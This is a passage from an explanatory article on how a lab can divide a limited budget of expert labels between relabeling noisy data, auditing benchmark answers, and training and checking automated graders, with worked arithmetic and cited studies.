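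The choice of which items to recheck mattered. With one of the models, rechecking 1,000 random items gave a lower score on all four tasks than labeling 12,000 items once. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels chosen by loss differed from the dataset's final label. Chen and colleagues also varied the split between labeling and rechecking for this task and found that labeling 8,000 items first and rechecking 2,000 worked best.

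Selecting by loss relies on a model learning correct labels before it memorizes wrong ones, so Chen and colleagues stopped training early. The method misses mistakes that follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern and give those labels a low loss. It also wastes money on checking correct labels for items that are hard for the model.

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores labeled and unlabeled items on one scale. For each labeled item, it uses the model's prediction, the annotators' votes and a small weight on pure guessing to estimate the probability that the current label is right. Annotators who often agree with others count for more. For an unlabeled item, it uses only the model's prediction and the guess. Experts then label the items with the lowest scores, whether or not they already have labels. If the model is equally confident about two items, one unlabeled and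 one with a single label that matches its prediction, the unlabeled one comes first. An item whose single label contradicts a confident model prediction can come before both.

On robot-steering data, allowing rechecks gave equal or better accuracy at every error rate tested, and Goh and Mueller call rechecking vital when the error rate is above 20%. They attribute the difference between their results and those of Lin and colleagues to better selection. But the method they compared against, which didn't allow rechecks, also used a different rule for choosing new items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rechecking. The errors were also random, which makes them easier for a model to spot than mistakes that depend on the item.

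Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, spend about 20% of the budget on asking the same annotator to label items again. Their method trains a second classifier on features learned by a neural network. The method first rechecks items close to the boundary between classes, then gradually shifts toward items whose labels conflict with those of similar items.

With 30% of labels wrong, this method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits late in training, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for random rechecking. With 10% of labels wrong, the methods were almost equally accurate. In a test where the annotator confused similar digits, such as 7 and 1, this method's final accuracy was 85%, compared with 70% when the whole budget went to new items.

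These results depend on the annotator's second answer being independent of the first. Forhad and Shi argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several, but this is true only if the annotator's repeated errors are independent. They may be independent when a physician misreads a number, but a physician who has never heard of the patient's disease will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

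### How many suspicious labels are wrong

The share of flagged labels that turn out to be wrong varies widely. In *Budget Sensitive Reannotation of Noisy Relation Classification Data Using Label Hierarchy*, Parekh, Anand and Awekar (2021) used a dataset of sentences about relationships between people and organizations, in which other researchers had already corrected the labels. They ranked the test sentences by how far several models' predictions were from the original label, so that confusing a parent with an age counted as worse than confusing two family relationships. The top 1,000 contained 566 wrong labels, about twice as many as a random 1,000 would have.

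An audit of cybersecurity tests was less successful. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions on which at least half the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the official one. An AI checker with access to authoritative sources then examined 998 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in 24% and right in 65%. At that rate, a lab that used experts for the second step would pay for about four checks per error found.

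Other signals don't require models to agree on an alternative. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes flagging test questions that strong models are no more likely to get right than weak ones. A language model then looks for a flaw and suggests a reason, and experts review its judgment.

Targeted checks can also bias a test in the models' favor. In Parekh and colleagues' experiment, models' scores rose after the first corrections, then fell well below their original level as the corrections covered more of the test. The first corrections mostly favored the models because they came from items where the models disagreed with the label. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators were found later. A lab that rechecks only its models' "wrong" answers will tend to overestimate accuracy, so it should also check some of the "right" ones.

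### Verifying hard questions

For hard items, reviewers often have to question the item as well as its label. The experts behind GPQA, the test of graduate-level science questions, followed roughly these steps:

1. An expert writes a question and its answer, which takes about 30 minutes.
2. A second expert in the same field answers the question and comments on it, in about 15 minutes.
3. The writer revises the question once.
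4. A third expert answers the revised version, also in about 15 minutes.
5. Three people from other fields try to answer it, at about 20 minutes each, to check that it really requires expertise.

These times come from an NYU post by one of the test's creators, who calls them rough. They add up to two hours per question, or about $200 at the average pay of almost $100 an hour. Writing takes only a quarter of that time. The whole dataset cost about $120,000.

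The people from other fields could earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Paying for accuracy gives checkers a reason to try hard, while a flat fee per item rewards them for agreeing quickly or guessing.

The expert checkers agreed with the writer's answer on 65% of the questions collected. The creators then read every response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the checker had described making a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises the estimate of sound questions to 74%. The remaining 26% may include more checkers' mistakes, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of flawed questions than a measurement.

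The most widely used part of GPQA, the "diamond" set, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Questions that meet this standard can still contain errors. On a question about quantum computing, the first checker admitted a careless mistake, accepted the official answer and said that a solver could have found it by elimination. The second noticed that the question attributed a property of physical processes to states. The question's only revision had already taken place, so this error remained, as did a wrong coefficient.

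Filtering like this also raises the cost of each remaining question, because rejected items lower the acceptance rate in the unit-cost formula. It makes the test easier too, because it removes some sound questions that were too hard for one of the checkers.

More expensive tests have had similar problems. FrontierMath consists of problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 in the dataset. The original vetting missed these errors, perhaps because checking a problem thoroughly can take as long as solving it.

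The biology research company FutureHouse checked Humanity's Last Exam, another test of expert knowledge, and found that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the company as blaming the incentive used to build the test. The organizers wanted questions that leading models failed, and models are likely to fail a question whose official answer is wrong.

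*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a later effort in which experts checked and repaired the exam. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been flawed. The project left out doubtful items because a flawed question distorts comparisons between models, whereas omitting it mainly reduces coverage. A lab with a training set has less reason to be strict, since it loses useful material whenever it discards a correct label.

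### Errors and real disagreement

The calculations so far assume that each item has one right label. Suppose 60% of competent physicians would recommend surgery for a patient and 40% would wait. The majority of a random panel of three would recommend surgery 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. The extra votes make the majority's choice more predictable without strengthening the case for surgery. They also give a better estimate of the share of physicians who favor surgery, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 100 votes.

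A single round of votes can't distinguish this patient from one with a definite diagnosis that 40% of physicians get wrong. Sheng and colleagues quote a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. The experts had trained at different places, so they may have learned different practices, but some may also have been wrong.

A lab can better judge whether a disagreement is an error by asking experts for their reasons, as GPQA did. If a physician withdraws an answer after seeing an overlooked test result, the disagreement was an error. If both physicians know the same facts and still weigh the risks differently, it probably wasn't. Asking the same physician again some weeks later also helps, because people are less likely to repeat a careless mistake than a considered opinion.

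When the disagreement is real, the lab can keep the distribution of labels instead of choosing one. Sheng and colleagues describe a way to train on that distribution. If three of five experts say "surgery" and two say "wait", the training set contains the case twice, labeled "surgery" with a weight of 0.6 and "wait" with a weight of 0.4. In their tests with 60% accurate labelers, this did at least as well as a majority vote and usually better. With 80% accurate labelers, it had no advantage.

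Like uncertainty sampling, a rule that rechecks the items with the most divided votes will keep requesting labels for the surgery case. Sheng and colleagues found a similar failure even when errors were purely random. The rule relabeled a few divided items many times and never returned to items whose first few labels were unanimous but wrong. Their better method estimated how likely the current majority was to be wrong, given the number of votes, and combined this with the model's uncertainty. It averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for giving every item the same number of labels. ActiveLab likewise gives lower priority to items that many annotators have already disagreed about.

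### Showing the checker a proposed answer

Checking takes less work than labeling if the expert can read a proposed answer instead of producing one. It saves the most work when the answer comes with evidence, such as a citation to look up or a calculation to follow. It saves little when the expert has to search for alternatives. For example, a physician who reads "lupus" at the end of a case history still has to consider the other diseases that could explain the symptoms.

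Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured both the savings and the bias. They asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims whose status they knew among the others, most of them altered to contain an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then saw an AI system's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided whether to accept the change. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger AI systems.

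Based on the researchers' counts of claims and shares of expert time, the first check took about 55% as long per claim as the original judgment, and later checks took about 30% as long. The specialists had already studied these claims, so a physician new to a case would probably save less time.

The published percentages for the hidden claims match the first round and correspond to these counts:

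| Specialist's own verdict | AI's verdict | Claims | Correct after the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists corrected four-fifths of their mistakes when the AI was right. When only the AI was wrong, its verdict led them to change a correct label to a wrong one on 4 of 23 claims (17%). When both were wrong, they corrected nothing, because the verdicts agreed and they had no reason to look again. The final labels were still more accurate than the AI's verdicts, 73% of which were right.

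Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims a second time, since Huang and colleagues had no group that did so without AI. The study may also understate the bias, because the specialists already had their own verdicts to defend, while a checker who sees the proposed answer first may never form an independent opinion.

Blind checks keep experts from being swayed by the existing labels. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts judged 153 questions from a database-query test without seeing which ones an AI audit had flagged as faulty. They agreed with the AI on 71% of the questions, compared with about 51% expected by chance. They confirmed 91% of the flags when two AI passes had both flagged the question and neither had called it borderline, but only 28% when the passes agreed less firmly. Experts who had seen the flags might have approved many of the weaker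 ones.

A blind check uses as much of the budget as a new label, so a lab can't do one for every item. It could show experts the proposed answer for most items and have them judge a random sample blind. If they find errors in 12% of the blind sample and 7% of the rest, they are probably overlooking many errors when they see the answer first, and the lab should use 12% as its estimate of the error rate. The lab also needs blind grades to correct an automated grader, because experts who have seen the grader's score tend to repeat its mistakes.

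## Splitting expert labels between training a model and checking it

A physician's blind grade can help train an automated grader or help measure how often the grader is wrong. It can't do both for the same grader, because models do better on the items they were trained on than on new ones. Suppose a lab trains a grader on 500 answers that physicians have graded. The grader might then agree with the physicians on 99% of those answers but on only 85% of new ones. If the lab used the same 500 grades to correct the grader's average score, the correction would be close to zero.

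Cross-fitting lets a lab use every label for both training and checking. The lab divides its labels into, say, five parts and trains five graders, each on a different four of the parts. It then checks each grader only on the part left out of that grader's training.

Five-fold cross-validation takes five training runs instead of one, and it measures five graders that each learned from 80% of the labels. If a lab then trains a single grader on all the labels, it has none left to check that grader and has to assume it is about as good as the five. A lab that needs one fixed grader with a known error rate still has to decide how many labels to set aside for checking.

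### The best share for training

Suppose a lab has n expert labels and wants to estimate a model's average accuracy. It trains an automated grader on n₁ of them and uses the other n − n₁ to correct the grader's average score, as in prediction-powered inference. If the grader scores a very large number of answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the grader's errors divided by the number of correcting labels. If training reduces the error variance in proportion to n₁^(−a), then

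variance of the estimate = k × n₁^(−a) / (n − n₁),

where k is a constant. This is smallest when n₁^a × (n − n₁) is largest. One more training label raises the first factor by a fraction a/n₁ and lowers the second by a fraction 1/(n − n₁). At the best split the two fractions are equal, so

n₁ / n = a / (1 + a).

If a is 0.3, the lab should use 23% of its labels for training and 77% for checking. Training should get more than half only if a is above 1, which would be an unusually steep learning curve. The share doesn't depend on k or on the number of labels.

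If training and checking labels have different prices, the same split applies to the money instead of the number of labels. With $100,000 and an a of 0.3, the lab should spend about $23,000 on training labels and $77,000 on checking labels. If it could train on easy items at $7.70 each but had to check on hard ones at $1,330 each, it would buy about 3,000 training labels and 58 checking labels. This assumes that the easy labels keep reducing the grader's errors on hard items at the same rate.

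### Errors that training can't remove

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, derive this rule and add a floor d, the variance that would remain after any amount of training:

variance of the estimate = (k × n₁^(−a) + d) / (n − n₁).

For a medical grader, the floor would include cases on which physicians disagree with each other. More training can't reduce that part, but more checking labels average it out along with everything else, so a higher floor lowers the best training share. The best n₁ no longer has a simple formula, but a computer can find it by solving

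a·k·n·n₁^(−a−1) − (1 + a)·k·n₁^(−a) = d.

They tested the rule on wine reviews by professional critics. They wanted to estimate the average rating of about 80,000 wines from the text of every review and a limited number of the ratings, which run from 80 to 100. Their fitted curve had a = 0.318, k = 11.06 and a floor of d = 2.17. Without the floor, 24% of the labels would go to training. With it, the best share for training is 14% of 1,000 labels, 10% of 10,000 and 7% of 100,000.

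The next table shows how much variance a poor split adds, calculated from the two formulas.

| Share of labels for training | Extra variance, no floor, a = 0.3 | Extra variance, wine reviews, 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 28% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 23% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 9% | 31% |
| 50% | 22% | 54% |
| 80% | 165% | 271% |

A lab loses a lot by training on most of its labels but little by training on somewhat too few. In Ye and colleagues' own trials with 10,000 labels, training on 10% worked best of the shares they tried, and shares from 5% to 20% did about as well.

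With 1,000 to 10,000 labels, their method had 48% to 54% lower variance than a plain average of the human ratings, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision. The worst method was to train on every label and average the predictions without correcting them. Its typical error was 2.2 to 3.2 times that of the plain average, which doesn't use the text.

The correction removes any constant error, so the predictor can be trained to minimize the variance of its errors instead of the usual mean squared error. This lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. But centering the ratings before training shrank the advantage to between 0.5% and 2.4%, so a lab can get most of the benefit from that simple step alone.

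The reported savings exclude another 10,000 rated reviews that the researchers used to fit the curve. A lab wouldn't need that many, because when the researchers also fitted curves from single training runs at a few small sizes, the resulting splits were noisier but only slightly less efficient.

Training a predictor beats the plain average only if the predictor explains a larger share of the variation in ratings than the share of labels used to train it. A capable model may need almost no training. With 1,000 labels, asking GPT-5.4 nano to predict the ratings and using every label for correction did about as well as training a predictor. When Ye and colleagues used training labels only to rescale the predictions of four such models, their rule set aside 30 to 250 labels for this.

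### Surveys and grading

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found a similar split by experiment. They used language models to simulate answers to a US survey of what people had eaten the previous day, and estimated average energy intake. With 1,000 human responses, they tried giving 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to fine-tuning and the rest to correction, repeating each split 100 times. The estimates were closest to the truth with 20% for fine-tuning. Larger fine-tuning shares brought some uncertain gains in precision, but also more bias. Krsteski and colleagues advise giving 60% to 80% of the responses to correction.

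In a separate comparison on three survey questions, the language models' uncorrected answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human responses reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But the simulated answers added little precision because they predicted the real ones poorly. On average, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 human responses alone.

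Both projects estimate averages, so the same arithmetic applies to grading when a lab wants an average, such as a model's accuracy. The lab would have to recalculate the exact share, because a and d depend on the task.

The advice changes if the lab will use the scores one at a time, for instance as rewards in reinforcement learning, because correcting the average doesn't make the individual scores more accurate. Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on all the responses when the goal is the best simulator rather than the best estimate. A lab that trains a grader to supply rewards should likewise use most of its labels for training, but it still needs some to check the grader. With 200 held-out labels, it could measure an agreement rate of 85% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

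### Accepting answers without review

A hospital or lab may want to accept some of a model's answers without having a physician read them. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied this with five models that answer questions about medical images. A small classifier uses the model's internal states to give each answer a confidence score, and the hospital or lab accepts answers that score above a threshold. It can use its labels to adapt the classifier, which was originally trained using everyday photographs. It can also use them to certify the threshold, which means showing with 95% confidence that at most 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

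The table shows the share of answers the site could accept on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans. The figures pool the five models and average over five random draws of the labels.

| Labels for adapting / certifying | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None / all | 0% | 6.8% |
| 25% / 75% | 14.5% | 32.1% |
| 50% / 50% | 9.8% | 37.6% |
| 75% / 25% | 0% | 26.9% |

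With 1,000 labels, adapting the classifier at all mattered more than the exact split. With 500, using a quarter of the labels for adaptation worked better than using half, but it still produced a certificate in only four of the five draws, compared with two for the even split.

When labels are scarce, they are better used for certification than for adaptation, because certification requires a minimum number of them. Under the rule that Khanmohammadi and colleagues use for a single model, 39 accepted answers without a mistake are just enough to certify the 20% limit. If 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 190 accepted answers are needed. At that error rate, if the threshold accepts half of all answers, the site needs about 380 labels for certification. Its 500 labels are enough if all of them go to certification, but not if half go to adaptation.

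This loss is greatest when the original classifier already works well. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the more accurate models, using all 500 labels to certify the original classifier let the site accept 48.7% of answers, compared with 5.1% after using half the labels for adaptation. With 1,000 labels, the site could accept more answers with adaptation (64.9%) than without it (54.1%).

A site can't safely skip the certificate. When the researchers picked the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on the labeled answers at or below 20%, with no margin for chance, the error rate on new questions was above 20% in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds.

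The results are still far from what a hospital would want. With a limit of 10% wrong answers, the pooled certificates almost disappeared, and with a limit of 5% there were none for any model. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and the certificates in the table cover new questions about the same images. When the certificate had to cover new images, the site could accept 30.6% of answers with an even split of 1,000 labels and none without adaptation. A medical lab with several questions about each patient should therefore count patients, not questions, when judging how much evidence it has.

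### Building, fitting and choosing a panel of graders

A lab that combines several automated graders has more ways to use its labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide them between three jobs:

- ranking the graders, to decide which ones to add to the panel first
- fitting a rule that turns the panel's verdicts into a prediction of the human label
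- choosing among the candidate panels and rules.

They suggest a default ratio of 1:2:1. On four datasets with 500 to 1,400 labels each, they also tried 1:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:2, and the prediction error hardly changed. On LLMBar, a test of whether graders recognize the answer that better follows instructions, the mean squared error stayed between 0.186 and 0.188.

The complexity of the fitted rule mattered more. The most flexible rule is a table with a separate prediction for every pattern of verdicts. Seven graders that can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" have 2,187 possible patterns, so a few hundred labels leave many patterns with few or none. Simpler rules, such as giving each grader a weight, had lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of them the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer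 depended on the exact combination of six verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations.

When a lab picks the grader that scores highest on a set of labels, that score also tends to overstate the grader's accuracy. Suppose a lab tests ten graders on 200 labels each, and all ten are really 80% accurate. If their scores vary independently, the highest score will average about 84%. Zhu and colleagues kept a separate set of test labels outside the budget, and a lab that wants to know its chosen panel's error rate has to do the same.

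### When an automated grader saves no labels

Even a fairly accurate grader can take more expert labels to check than it saves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare grading a model's answers directly with using the same experts to measure a grader's mistakes. Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If it accepts a share q of all answers, then

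model's accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f).

When s and f are close together, dividing by the small gap magnifies any error in the measured rates. The grader saves labels only if the gap between s and f is large compared with the random error in measuring them. If p is the model's accuracy, the condition is

(s − f) × √(p(1 − p)) > p × √(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p) × √(f(1 − f)).

Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and a grader accepts 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The grader is right about 88% of the answers, but checking it would take about 53% more expert labels than grading the model's answers directly. If the grader accepted only 10% of wrong answers, checking it would take less than half as many labels as direct grading.

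Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of grader and graded model on each of two tests. Only 6 pairs met the condition on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet checking its judgments would have taken four times as many labels as grading the answers directly. The largest saving was 31%, when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

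The grader also has computing costs, so the six pairs that met the condition would save money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $7.70 per label, five of the six would save money.

The comparison favors the grader in one way, because it leaves out the work of finding wrong answers to check. In the example, more than a third of the checking labels should go to wrong answers, but only a fifth of the answers are wrong, so physicians would have to grade extra answers to find enough wrong ones.

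Choi and colleagues' condition is also too strict, because it uses the experts' grades only to measure the grader's two rates. Expert grades on a random sample of answers also measure the model's accuracy directly. PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference that weights the grader's scores, uses both kinds of information. With the same grader and a very large number of its scores, PPI++ would need about 36% fewer expert labels than direct grading. A lab shouldn't reject a grader only because it fails this condition, but the lab should check that its planned method would save labels.

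### Which difficulty levels the checks must cover

All these methods assume that the answers used to check the grader resemble the ones it will score. If a lab checks its grader only on easy items, it doesn't know the grader's error rate on hard ones. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers at both levels, but accepts 10% of wrong answers to easy items and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, where mistakes are more difficult to spot. If the model gets 40% of the hard items right, the grader accepts 68% of its answers to them. Correcting that figure with the error rates from easy items still gives an estimated accuracy of 68%, which is 28 points too high.

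A correction that works on average can also be wrong for part of the data. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to everyone, which reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. Certificates have the same limitation. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, a site has to label and certify again if its scanners, patients or style of question change.

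Training labels can cover fewer difficulty levels than checking labels, since a grader trained on easy items sometimes helps with hard ones. The checking labels have to cover every level at which the lab will rely on the grader, with enough at each level to measure its error rate there. Even 30 wrong answers to hard items are a weak check, because a grader that rejects all 30 could still be accepting almost 10% of such answers. If 60% of the model's answers to hard items are wrong, finding 30 wrong ones takes about 50 expert labels, or $66,500 at $1,330 each. A lab that can't afford this should use the grader only for easy and medium items, and have experts grade any answers to hard items that it needs checked.
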